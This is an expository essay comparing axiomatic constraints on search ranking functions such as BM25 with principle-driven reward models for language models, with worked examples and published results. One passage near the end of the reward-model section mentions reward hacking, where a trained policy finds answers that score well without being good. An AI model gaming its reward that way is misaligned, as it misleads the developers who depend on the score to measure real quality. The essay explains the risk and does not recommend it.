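# Retrieval axioms as a precedent for principle-driven reward models

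## How search engines score documents and reward models score answers

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find the texts in a large collection that meet a person's need for information. Its central tool is the ranking function, a formula or program that gives a document a numerical score for a query. A search engine sorts its documents by score and shows the top of the list. Since 2004, some researchers in the field have been writing formal rules, called axioms or constraints, for how the score should behave. Under one such rule, if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word must get the higher score.

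A reward model does a similar job in artificial intelligence. It takes a prompt (a person's request to an AI system) and an answer, and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers train language models (programs that write text one word or word fragment at a time) to produce answers that score highly. Since 2022, they have increasingly built reward models around principles written in ordinary language, such as "support claims with evidence". By then, retrieval researchers had spent nearly two decades learning which of their rules held up in tests, which conflicted with each other and which a writer could exploit. Whether any of that experience applies to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of score are.

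### What a ranking function counts

*Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2011) uses S(Q, D) for the score of document D for query Q. The query is usually a few words. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) defines it as a representation, possibly a poor one, of what the user wants to know, and defines relevance as a relation between the document and that underlying need, as the user judges it. The ranking function uses only the words of the query and document, not the underlying need. Classical ranking functions also ignore word order and reduce the query and document to a "bag of words", a list of terms and their counts.

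For the query "bridge corrosion", a document that contains "corrosion" five times is probably more about corrosion than one that contains it once, so it should score higher. This is the term frequency (TF) part of the formula. If "bridge" appears in 400 documents of a collection and "corrosion" in only 50, a match on "corrosion" should also count for more, because it narrows the search much further. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a weight that is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. *Term-Weighting Approaches in Automatic Text Retrieval* (Salton and Buckley, 1988) gives log N/n as a typical form, where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

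The remaining part corrects for length. A long document repeats its words more often and contains more different words, so it matches more queries by chance. Length normalisation reduces this advantage. The right amount of correction depends on why documents are long, for which Robertson and Zaragoza give two hypotheses. Under the verbosity hypothesis, a long document covers the same ground as a short one in more words, so the function should divide the word counts by the length. Under the scope hypothesis, the author had more to say, and in the extreme case the document is like several documents joined together. Dividing by length would then lower its score for covering more. Real collections mix the two, which supports a partial correction.

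These parts can affect a document's score in opposite ways. Length normalisation may rank a long document with many occurrences of a query word below a short one with few, and IDF may let one occurrence of a rare word outweigh many of a common one. Fang and colleagues say the difficulty lies in regulating such interactions, which their seven constraints address.

### BM25, with small numbers

The best-known formula to combine all this is BM25. In the form that Robertson and Zaragoza give, each query word t contributes the product of an IDF weight and a damped word count, and the score is the sum over the query words:

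$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\times\frac{tf_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_t}$$

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length, and avdl is the average document length in the collection. The user chooses the constants k₁ and b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances. Many published versions multiply the second fraction by (k₁ + 1), which scales every score by the same factor and so doesn't change the order of the documents.

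Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents with an average length of 500 words, and "bridge" occurs in 400 of them and "corrosion" in 50. The IDF weights are ln(9,600.5/400.5) = 3.18 for "bridge" and ln(9,950.5/50.5) = 5.28 for "corrosion". In this example, k₁ is 1.2 and b is 0.75. Document A is 500 words long and contains "bridge" three times and "corrosion" once. Its length is average, so the bracket equals 1 and the damped counts are 3/(1.2 + 3) = 0.714 and 1/(1.2 + 1) = 0.455. Multiplying these by the weights gives 2.27 for "bridge" and 2.40 for "corrosion", which add up to a score of 4.67. Three variations show what each part of the formula does.

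| Document | "bridge" | "corrosion" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 words, 3 and 1 occurrences | 2.27 | 2.40 | 4.67 |
| Same counts, but 1,000 words long | 1.87 | 1.70 | 3.57 |
| 500 words, "bridge" 20 times | 3.00 | 2.40 | 5.40 |
| 500 words, "corrosion" 3 times | 2.27 | 3.77 | 6.04 |

Doubling the length lowers the document's score by more than a point. Seventeen extra occurrences of "bridge" add only 0.73, while two extra occurrences of "corrosion" add 1.37. The damped count approaches 1 as tf grows but never reaches it, a property that Robertson and Zaragoza call saturation. Every document in this collection therefore scores below 8.46, the sum of the two IDF weights, however often it repeats the query terms.

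### Finding formulas by trial, 1988 to 1996

Before 2004, researchers settled such choices mostly through experiments on test collections. A test collection is a fixed set of documents and queries, with human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The most influential ones came from the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began organising in the early 1990s. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, used one with about 743,000 documents, including newspaper articles, patents and technical abstracts, ranging in length from a line or two to several hundred thousand words. That was too many to read for every query, so a panel of experts judged only the documents that participating systems had ranked near the top, and found 281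 relevant documents per query on average.

A ranking measure uses the relevance judgments to turn an ordered list into a number. Precision is the share of the documents down to some point in the list that are relevant. Mean average precision (MAP) takes the precision at the position of each relevant document, averages those values for each query, and then averages over queries. If a query has two relevant documents, in positions 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses only the first relevant document for each query and averages one divided by its position over queries, so a first relevant document in position 4 counts as 0.25. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) allows degrees of relevance. It adds up the documents' relevance grades, giving less weight to documents further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best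 possible order.

Salton and Buckley's 1988 comparison is a large-scale example of the experimental approach. They tried 1,800 combinations of term weights, 287 of them distinct, on six collections of between 1,033 and 12,684 documents, and ranked the combinations from 1 to 287 on each. The results agreed well on five of the six collections. The best full combination of TF, IDF and length normalisation had an average rank of 11.2, while counting how many query words a document contains had an average rank of 260. On the sixth collection, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the combination that did best on the other five ranked only 116th, and a weighting that ignored term frequency in the documents ranked 8th. Salton and Buckley explained that the documents in that collection were lists of about 20 index terms, most of which occurred once, so word counts and length normalisation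 could do little to distinguish them. This explanation is plausible, but the result still shows that a formula's success on several collections did not guarantee its success on the next one.

Robertson and Walker wanted more guidance from theory. They started from a probabilistic model in which each document either is or is not about the concept behind a word, and the word's count follows a random distribution with a higher average in documents that are. The model yields an exact weight for the word, but that weight depends on four quantities per word that nobody can observe directly. They therefore replaced it with a much simpler formula, tf/(k₁ + tf), where tf is the word's count. Like the exact weight, it starts at zero, rises with the count and levels off at a ceiling. The theory gave no value for k₁, so they tried several. On 50 TREC queries, average precision was 0.199 with k₁ at 0,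 which ignores the counts, 0.300 at 1, 0.303 at 2, 0.259 at 10 and 0.179 at 50.

Those figures are for BM11, which fully corrects word counts for document length. BM15 leaves the counts uncorrected. On the shorter queries, BM15 scored 0.214, slightly better than the formula that ignores counts. On longer queries, averaging 81 words, it scored 0.074, below the 0.085 of the formula without counts, while BM11 scored 0.263. The idea that more occurrences mean more relevance is sound, but because documents in this collection varied so much in length, applying it hurt results on the longer queries unless the formula also corrected for length.

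BM25 followed in the same year, when Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994) merged the two versions with a constant b in *Okapi at TREC-3*, their paper for the third TREC conference. The formula is BM11 at b = 1 and BM15 at b = 0, and they usually set b around 0.75. They described the gain as slight and the drawback as "another parameter to be guessed", and the paper includes no comparison of different values. Fang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that, after more than a decade, nobody had found a function consistently more robust and effective than BM25.

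Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996) took a different route to length normalisation in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*. They sorted 741,856 TREC documents by length and divided them into 742 bins, nearly all of 1,000 documents. For 50 queries, assessors had identified 9,805 relevant query–document pairs, and Singhal and colleagues computed the share that fell into each bin. They did the same for the 50,000 documents that a search engine returned, taking the top 1,000 for each query. Plotted against document length, the first set of shares gives the chance of relevance and the second gives the chance of retrieval. If the length correction is right, the two curves should lie close together.

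They did not. The engine used cosine normalisation, then the most common method, which divides a document's term weights by the length of its weight vector. It returned short documents more often than their relevance warranted and long ones less often. The curves crossed at one length, which the three researchers called the pivot. Their remedy was to rotate the correction around that point, so that it became harsher on short documents and milder on long ones:

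$$\text{new factor}=(1-\text{slope})\times\text{pivot}+\text{slope}\times\text{old factor}$$

Average precision rose from 0.2840 to 0.3171, an improvement of 11.7%, with the pivot at the average value of the old factor and the slope at 0.75. A slope chosen on 150 other queries gave an improvement of 10.7%. Singhal and colleagues also examined six parts of the collection separately and found the same bias in cosine normalisation on all of them. The plots showed that the pivoted version retrieved documents longer than about 20,000 bytes far too often, because the cosine factor grows more slowly than the number of different words in a document. They replaced the cosine factor with that number, pivoted it in the same way and combined it with a new damping of the word counts, which raised average precision to 0.3361.

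Dividing the pivoted factor by the pivot gives (1 − slope) + slope × (old factor/average factor), which has the same form as the length term in BM25. The BM25 term came from a compromise between two hypotheses about why authors write long documents, while the pivoted factor came from comparing two curves. Such agreement suggested that the successful formulas had something in common that could be stated independently of any of them. Evaluation measures such as MAP could not identify what it was. Fang and colleagues observe that a difference in MAP shows which function did better on a collection but gives little indication of why. Well-tuned functions also often reach similar MAP values while returning different documents.

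### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model learns to score answers from comparisons, rather than using a written formula like the one Robertson and Walker gave for relevance. It is a neural network, usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a person reads a prompt x and two answers and marks the better one. Each training record contains the prompt, the preferred answer y_w (for "wins") and the rejected answer y_l (for "loses"). Collecting such comparisons typically costs less than having experts write example answers.

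To get from choices to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, which belongs to a family of choice models that earlier researchers applied to the perception of stimuli and to the way city dwellers choose between means of transport. It assumes that the value a person perceives in an answer is the answer's true score r plus some random noise. With noise of a particular form, the probability that the person prefers y_w depends only on the difference between the two scores:

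$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 0 means an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the pairs.

The margin loss is an older alternative that is also common in training rankers. It measures how far the preferred answer's lead in score falls short of a fixed margin m, and is zero if there is no shortfall: max(0, m − (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))). The two losses behave differently once the model scores the preferred answer higher.

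| Lead of the preferred answer | Bradley–Terry loss | Margin loss, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the margin loss, a pair stops affecting training once the preferred answer scores at least m higher than the other, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss every pair continues to widen the gap, with an effect that shrinks as the gap grows. Some developers combine the two by subtracting m from the score difference inside σ, using a larger m when the annotator strongly preferred one answer.

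The finished reward model then serves to train a second network, the policy, which is the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times. The objective, in the form that Zeng and colleagues give, is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage. In theory the best policy under that objective has a simple form:

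$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible. The reference model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the second answer's share rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 86%.

### What a principle adds

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows that a preference pair records which answer was chosen but not why. The prompt is a question about how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and includes a short draft with an apology and a new deadline. The rejected answer advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the preference to politeness and professionalism, and most people would agree, but the preferred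 answer is also longer and includes a draft. A network trained on thousands of such choices may learn to favor politeness, length, drafts or some blend of them, and its developers cannot directly see which.

A principle-driven reward model uses criteria written in words. In the most direct version, the model takes a principle as an additional input. Its score, r(x, y, p), is the quality of answer y to prompt x with respect to principle p, so the ranking of two answers may reverse when p changes from "be courteous" to "be brief". In other versions, the principles guide the people or machines that label pairs of answers, or a judging model checks an answer against each principle and adds up the results. The principles may form a constitution, which is a general list for all prompts, or a rubric for a single prompt. In all these versions, people can read, dispute and amend the principles. However,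 the wording does not settle how a network should apply "support claims with evidence" to a given answer, which leaves more room for interpretation than a rule about counting words.

### The parallel, and where it stops

Scoring documents and scoring answers are formally similar tasks. S(Q, D) and r(x, y) both map a request and a text to a number. In both cases the request imperfectly expresses what somebody wants, and the judgments that researchers treat as correct come from people. Both functions are also tested on how they order texts. Developers commonly check a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher in pairs it wasn't trained on, and ranking measures are higher when a retrieval function places relevant documents above irrelevant ones. An axiom and a preference label even have the same form, an inequality between two scores for the same request. An axiom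 applies to every pair of documents that differ in the way it describes, rather than to a single pair, so it is in effect a rule for producing labels without an annotator.

The size of the scores matters more for reward models than for search engines. A search engine needs scores only to put documents in order. Robertson and Zaragoza rely on this throughout their derivation of BM25, dropping or transforming parts of the score where this leaves the ranking unchanged, and they warn that the result is no longer a usable estimate of the probability of relevance. Reward models allow some freedom too, since adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt affects neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the best policy. But doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, which in the example above is the difference between 45% and 86%. Two reward models that order every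 pair of answers the same way can therefore train quite different policies.

The largest difference is in how the score is used. BM25 sorts documents that already exist, so an error in it misplaces the documents that trigger the error. Most of those documents were written by people who weren't thinking about BM25. Some web authors do write for the ranking function, for instance by stuffing pages with keywords, but usually without knowing the formula. A policy is trained directly on the reward model's scores for answers it has just generated, and every update moves it towards whatever scored well. Zeng and colleagues count this among the method's strengths because it lets the policy find good answers that no human demonstrator had written. The policy can also find answers that score well but are not good, a failure known as reward hacking, so an error in the reward model can change what the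 policy writes.

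## Seven constraints on ranking functions, 2004 to 2011

Bruza and Huibers (1994) had already proposed comparing retrieval methods by their axioms instead of by experiment. *Investigating Aboutness Axioms using Information Fields* translates each method into a logical structure and extracts its underlying assumptions. It uses this approach to show that Boolean retrieval, where a query joins words with AND, OR and NOT, is more powerful than a strict form of coordinate retrieval, which counts the words that the query and the document share.

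In *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004) observed that theories of relevance rarely produced a good scoring formula until somebody adjusted it by hand, and that the adjustments kept leading back to TF, IDF and length normalisation. These ingredients seemed necessary, but nobody had defined mathematically what was necessary about them. They wrote down six constraints that any reasonable ranking function should satisfy and checked three well-known formulas against them. A longer paper by Fang and colleagues in 2011 covered seven constraints and four formulas.

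### The constraints

Below, c(t, D) is the number of times word t occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length, and td(t) is any reasonable measure of how well t discriminates between documents, such as its IDF. The examples reuse the collection of 10,000 documents, of which 400 contain "bridge" and 50 contain "corrosion".

Three constraints deal with term frequency in documents of equal length. TFC1 applies to a query that consists of a single word q:

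$$|D_1|=|D_2|,\quad c(q,D_1)>c(q,D_2)\;\Rightarrow\; S(Q,D_1)>S(Q,D_2)$$

If one 500-word article contains "corrosion" five times and another contains it once, the first must score higher for the query "corrosion".

TFC2 makes the returns diminish. Take three documents of equal length, where D₁ contains q at least once, D₂ contains it once more than D₁, and D₃ once more than D₂. The rise in score from D₁ to D₂ must then be larger than the rise from D₂ to D₃.

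BM25 behaves this way. In a document of average length, the first "corrosion" adds 2.40 points to the score, the second adds 0.90 and the third adds 0.47.

TFC3 favours documents that match more of the query. Suppose that q₁ and q₂ are equally discriminating, that D₁ contains only q₁, and that D₂ contains both words with the same total number of occurrences:

$$c(q_1,D_1)=c(q_1,D_2)+c(q_2,D_2),\quad c(q_2,D_1)=0\;\Rightarrow\; S(Q,D_1)<S(Q,D_2)$$

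If "bridge" and "corrosion" were equally rare, an article with two occurrences of each would have to rank above an article of the same length with "bridge" four times and "corrosion" not at all. Fang and colleagues treated this rule as a consequence of TFC2 in 2004 and listed it separately in 2011. It doesn't quite follow from TFC2, which applies only to documents that already contain the word and so doesn't constrain how much the first occurrence adds to the score.

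The term discrimination constraint, TDC, covers rare and common words. Starting from a document D, imagine two additions of equal length, D₁ made up only of the word q₁ and D₂ only of q₂:

$$td(q_1)>td(q_2)\;\Rightarrow\; S(Q,D\cup D_1)>S(Q,D\cup D_2)$$

If two articles are identical except that one ends with the word "corrosion" and the other with "bridge", the one ending with the rarer word must score higher for the query "bridge corrosion".

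The other three constraints apply when lengths differ. LNC1 concerns a word t that is not in the query. If D₂ contains t once more than D₁ does and the two documents otherwise have the same words, then

$$S(Q,D_1)\ge S(Q,D_2)$$

Adding a word that isn't in the query must not raise an article's score. For example, adding "Tuesday" must not raise its score for "bridge corrosion". Researchers still use this rule as a test. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025), BM25 satisfied it almost perfectly, while two neural rankers often violated it.

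LNC2 limits the penalty on long documents. For any k > 1, if D₂ contains at least one query word and D₁ consists of k copies of D₂ joined together, then

$$|D_1|=k\,|D_2|,\quad c(w,D_1)=k\,c(w,D_2)\text{ for every word } w\;\Rightarrow\; S(Q,D_1)\ge S(Q,D_2)$$

Under one constraint, an article pasted twice into the same file must not score lower than the article on its own. Fang and colleagues explicitly set redundancy aside, although readers don't want to read the same text twice. The doubled article is a clear example of a longer document that covers its subject in the same proportions.

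TF-LNC settles what happens when the extra words are query words. For a one-word query,

$$c(q,D_1)>c(q,D_2),\quad |D_1|=|D_2|+c(q,D_1)-c(q,D_2)\;\Rightarrow\; S(Q,D_1)>S(Q,D_2)$$

If somebody adds "corrosion" to a 500-word article, the article grows to 501 words, but its score for "corrosion" must still go up.

The 2004 paper says that none of its constraints can be derived from the others, a mistake that the 2011 paper corrects. TFC1 follows from two others, TF-LNC and LNC1. Under TF-LNC, adding occurrences of the query word to a document raises its score. Under LNC1, then deleting the same number of unrelated words cannot lower the score. The resulting document has its original length, more query words and a higher score. Fang and colleagues kept TFC1 anyway because it is the most intuitive of the seven.

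They offered the constraints as necessary but not sufficient conditions. A function that breaks one may perform poorly, but so may a function that satisfies all seven. BM15, the version of BM25 without length correction, satisfies them all as long as its IDF weights are positive, because none of them requires a length correction. LNC1 forbids only a reward for padding, and the other two length constraints forbid only an excessive penalty. Yet on Robertson and Walker's longer queries, BM15 did far worse than BM11, which corrects fully for length.

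### An axiom that was too strong

The TDC of 2004 was a different rule. It required that, of two documents with equal length and the same total number of query-word occurrences, the one with more occurrences of the rarer word score at least as high as the other. Fang and colleagues found that pivoted normalisation, BM25 and Dirichlet all violated it in some cases. They called this surprising, and suggested that formulas improved to satisfy all the constraints would presumably perform better.

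By 2011 they had concluded that the fault lay in the axiom rather than in BM25. Their example is the query "SVM tutorial", where "SVM" is the rarer word and stands for support vector machine, a machine learning method. Under the old axiom, a document with 99 occurrences of "SVM" and one of "tutorial" had to score at least as high as one with 50 of each, although the balanced document looks more like what the user wants. If "SVM" occurs in 50 of the 10,000 documents and "tutorial" in 400, and both documents are of average length, BM25 gives the lopsided document 6.66 and the balanced one 8.26, which violates the axiom but correctly ranks the balanced document higher.

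The 2011 replacement is essentially a rule that Shi and colleagues had proposed in 2005. It changed the result for all three formulas from "satisfies TDC under some conditions" to "satisfies TDC", although the formulas themselves had not changed. Zhai and Fang's 2013 tutorial, *Axiomatic Analysis and Optimization of Information Retrieval Models*, presents the two versions as a first and a second attempt.

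BM25 satisfies the second version of TDC if D initially contains neither query word, but can violate it if D can be any document. Suppose D already contains "corrosion" 20 times and never contains "bridge". In BM25, another "corrosion" then adds about 0.01 to the score and a first "bridge" adds about 1.4, so adding the more common word raises the score more, again for good reason. For documents that contain both words, Fang and colleagues derive a version that also requires that the rarer word not already occur more often than the more common one.

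Such mistakes are hard to avoid because an axiom must hold for every pair of documents that fits its description, including pairs its author never considered. "Prefer rarer words" is sensible advice, and the SVM example arises only when a formal rule applies it without limit.

### Checking four formulas

The value of a formal constraint is that a researcher can test a formula against it with algebra, before running any queries. Pivoted normalisation shows how this works. In the version that Fang and colleagues analysed, the score is

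$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\frac{1+\ln(1+\ln c(t,D))}{(1-s)+s\,\frac{|D|}{avdl}}\; c(t,Q)\,\ln\frac{N+1}{df(t)}$$

Here df(t) is the number of documents that contain t, and s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the length correction. The formula satisfies all three TFCs, as well as TDC and LNC1, for any s, but whether it satisfies LNC2 depends on s.

Take a document of average length that contains a query word c times, and join k copies of it. The IDF and query factors are the same for both documents and cancel out. For the original, |D|/avdl = 1, so the denominator is 1. For the long version, |D|/avdl = k, and the denominator becomes 1 + s(k − 1). Write tf₂ = 1 + ln(1 + ln c) for the original's damped count and tf₁ = 1 + ln(1 + ln kc) for the long version's. LNC2 then requires

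$$\frac{tf_1}{1+s(k-1)}\ge tf_2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s\le\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{tf_1}{tf_2}-1\right)$$

With k = 2 and a word that occurs once in the original, tf₂ = 1 and tf₁ = 1 + ln(1 + ln 2) = 1.527, so s can be at most 0.53. If the word occurs twice, tf₂ is 1.527, tf₁ is 1.870 and the limit falls to 0.22. At ten occurrences it is 0.09. The limit falls because the denominator grows linearly with length, while the count passes through two logarithms, so doubling a larger count raises tf by less. With s = 0.5, duplicating the text of a document that contains the word twice would cut its score by 18%.

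Fang and colleagues conclude that s should generally stay below 0.4 and often well below it. Singhal and colleagues' slope of 0.75 is consistent with this conclusion because they applied it to the cosine factor, which grows far more slowly than document length. TF-LNC also sets an upper limit on s, but this limit is seldom restrictive. For a document of average length in a collection averaging 500 words, s is unrestricted when a query term's count rises from one to two, and the limit falls to 0.33 only when the count rises from 99 to 100.

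BM25 avoids this problem with length because it corrects the term count for length before damping it. When b is below 1, doubling a document doubles the count but less than doubles the length correction, (1 − b) + b·dl/avdl, so the corrected count and the score both rise. At b = 1, both stay the same. BM25 also satisfies TF-LNC, so the constraints place no limit on b, and Fang and colleagues predicted that BM25 would be less sensitive to b than pivoted normalisation is to s.

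BM25's weakness is its IDF weight, ln((N − df + 0.5)/(df + 0.5)), which is negative when a word occurs in more than half the documents because the ratio is then below 1. If "the" occurs in 9,500 of the 10,000 documents, its weight is ln(500.5/9,500.5) = −2.94, so every match on "the" lowers the score. A document of average length with one "the" loses 1.34 points, and one with 30 loses 2.83, which violates TFC1. Padding the first document with irrelevant words to a length of 1,000 reduces its loss to 0.95, which violates LNC1. With a negative weight, BM25 also violates TFC2, TFC3, LNC2 and TF-LNC for similar reasons, and satisfies only TDC. For a query such as "what causes the corrosion", a document with "corrosion" once and "the" 30 times gets 2.40 − 2.83 = −0.43 from those two words, which is less than the zero that a document with no query words would get.

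A keyword query seldom includes such words, while a query written in full sentences almost always does. Fang and colleagues therefore predicted that BM25 would do badly on verbose queries. They also proposed a repair, which replaces the IDF with the one from the pivoted formula, ln((N + 1)/df). This weight can't be negative. For "the" it is 0.05, while for "corrosion" it is 5.30 instead of 5.28 and for "bridge" 3.22 instead of 3.18. The repaired formula satisfies all seven constraints. (It still over-penalised very long documents, as Lv and Zhai showed the same year with a further constraint and a variant called BM25+.)

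The third formula comes from the language modelling approach, which treats each document as a source of random words and asks how probable it is that this source would produce the query. Because most documents lack some query words, the method mixes each document's word frequencies with those of the whole collection, a step known as Dirichlet prior smoothing:

$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D} c(t,Q)\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{c(t,D)}{\mu\,p(t|C)}\right)+|Q|\ln\frac{\mu}{|D|+\mu}$$

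Here p(t|C) is the share of word t in the whole collection, and a larger μ gives the collection more influence. This formula meets every constraint unconditionally except LNC2, which holds when c(t, D) ≥ |D| · p(t|C), meaning that the document contains the word at least as often as an average stretch of text of that length. Content words nearly always meet this condition. If "corrosion" makes up one word in 100,000, a 500-word document would contain it 0.005 times on average, so one occurrence is enough.

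PL2, the formula added in 2011, belongs to a family called divergence from randomness. It gives weight to a word when the word's count in a document departs from what a random scattering would produce. PL2 first adjusts the count for document length, changing it from c(t, D) to c(t, D) · log₂(1 + c · avdl/|D|), where the plain c is a constant the user sets. PL2 satisfies none of the constraints unconditionally. LNC2 and TF-LNC require c to be at least |D|/avdl, which is 1 for a document of average length, and TDC also sets a lower limit on c. The TFCs and LNC1 fail for words that occur more than about once per document on average. The proposed repair drops such words from the query.

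| Formula | TFC1–3 | TDC | LNC1 | LNC2 | TF-LNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivoted | yes | yes | yes | if s is small | if s is small |
| Dirichlet | yes | yes | yes | for content words | yes |
| BM25 | if IDF ≥ 0 | yes | if IDF ≥ 0 | if IDF ≥ 0 | if IDF ≥ 0 |
| BM25, new IDF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PL2 | for rarer words | if c is large | for rarer words | if c is large | if c is large |
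| PL2, common words dropped | yes | if c is large | yes | if c is large | if c is large |

### Testing the predictions

Fang and colleagues built seven test collections from TREC material: news articles from the Associated Press (AP), technical reports from the US Department of Energy (DOE), government documents from the *Federal Register* (FR), a mixture of those three (ADF), a set of web pages, and the main collections of TREC-7 and TREC-8. Each collection held between 165,000 and 528,000 documents, and the average document length ranged from 117 words for DOE to 1,338 for FR. There were four types of query: short keyword (a title), short verbose (one sentence), long verbose (several sentences), and long keyword. Long keyword queries were available for only four collections, so there were 25 combinations of collection and query type. For each combination and formula, they tried a range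 of parameter values and reported the best result.

The best value of s for pivoted normalisation was between 0.01 and 0.3 in all 25 combinations, below the predicted ceiling of 0.4, and performance fell markedly when s was large. BM25's performance varied much less as b went from 0.1 to 1. For PL2, the best value of c was between 2 and 50, above the predicted minimum of 1.

Document length partly explains these successes, independently of the axioms. In all seven collections, relevant documents were longer than the average document, and in FR they were about nine times as long. A weak length penalty suits such data whether or not LNC2 is a sound rule. The researchers identified the danger by analysis, without looking at the data, but they still had to find the best value below 0.4 by trial.

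The 2004 version of TDC implied that μ in the Dirichlet formula should be at least about the average document length. In the experiments, the best μ was between 800 and 20,000 and exceeded the average length in every combination, while small values did noticeably worse. By 2011 Fang and colleagues had come to regard this version of TDC as too strong and had replaced it, and with the new version they found no bound on μ. The old version's prediction had nevertheless held up as well as LNC2's.

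On keyword queries, the formulas performed about equally and the repairs made almost no difference. BM25 and its repaired version had identical MAP, to two decimals, on short keyword queries in all seven collections, and on long ones they differed by at most 0.01. Long verbose queries gave a very different picture, shown here as MAP at each formula's best setting:

| Collection | Pivoted | Dirichlet | BM25 | BM25, new IDF | PL2 | PL2, common words dropped |
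|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| DOE | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| FR | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| ADF | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Web | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TREC-7 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| TREC-8 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

On the AP collection, a new IDF raised BM25's MAP from 0.03 to 0.30. On short verbose queries, the same change raised it from 0.08 to 0.19. For both repairs, the probability of improvements this consistent arising by chance was below 0.013. On the web collection, however, the original BM25 scored 0.23 on long verbose queries, slightly ahead of pivoted normalisation, and the analysis doesn't explain this exception.

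### The same gain from deleting stop words

The repair of BM25 comes close to a controlled experiment. Fang and colleagues changed one component, held the rest of the formula and the data constant, and predicted from the algebra which queries would benefit. But a negative IDF weight breaks six constraints, and making it positive restores all six at once, so the results can't show which of them matter for good ranking. Robertson and Walker had already discussed negative IDF in 1997, as the 2011 paper acknowledges, so the fault was known before the axiomatic analysis.

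Another, much simpler remedy was to remove stop words, which are very frequent words such as "the" and "of" that many search systems delete before scoring. Fang and colleagues kept them on purpose, arguing that a robust function should discount them by itself and that a stop list would add another setting to tune. In 2004 they left repeating the experiments without stop words to future work. In 2011 they acknowledged that removing stop words might have a similar effect to their repair of PL2, but they didn't compare the two.

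Dolamic and Savoy, of the University of Neuchâtel, had by then done so for BM25. *When Stopword Lists Make the Difference* (2009) compared the original formula with one that adds 1 inside the logarithm of the IDF, which also keeps the weight positive. The English collection had 169,477 newspaper articles and 284 queries, each made up of a title and a description. The French one had 177,452 articles and 299 queries. Dolamic and Savoy removed a long list of stop words (571 in English, 464 in French), a short list (9 and 20) or none, and measured MAP.

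| Formula | Long list removed | Short list removed | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, English | 0.4516 | 0.4402 | 0.3839 |
| BM25 with positive IDF, English | 0.4520 | 0.4589 | 0.4595 |
| BM25, French | 0.4321 | 0.4286 | 0.2457 |
| BM25 with positive IDF, French | 0.4332 | 0.4311 | 0.4302 |

The repair's gain is 0.0004 in English and 0.0011 in French with a long stop list, compared with 0.0756 and 0.1845 without one. A later comparison is consistent with this. In *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) ran eight variants of BM25 on three news collections with identical text processing, including stop word removal, and found no significant differences. On one collection, adding 1 inside the logarithm raised average precision from 0.2526 to 0.2533. They still thought a variant that avoids negative scores might be worth using.

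The stop list and the repaired IDF correct the same fault, because deleting "the" from a query removes a word on which BM25 breaks the constraints. These results therefore don't refute the axioms. On English, the repaired formula with no stop list even did slightly better than the original with 571 words removed. But the comparison does weaken the practical claim. The increase from 0.03 to 0.30 measures the benefit to a system that indexes every word and receives queries several sentences long. A list of common words, which can be written without any axioms, already provided most of that benefit.

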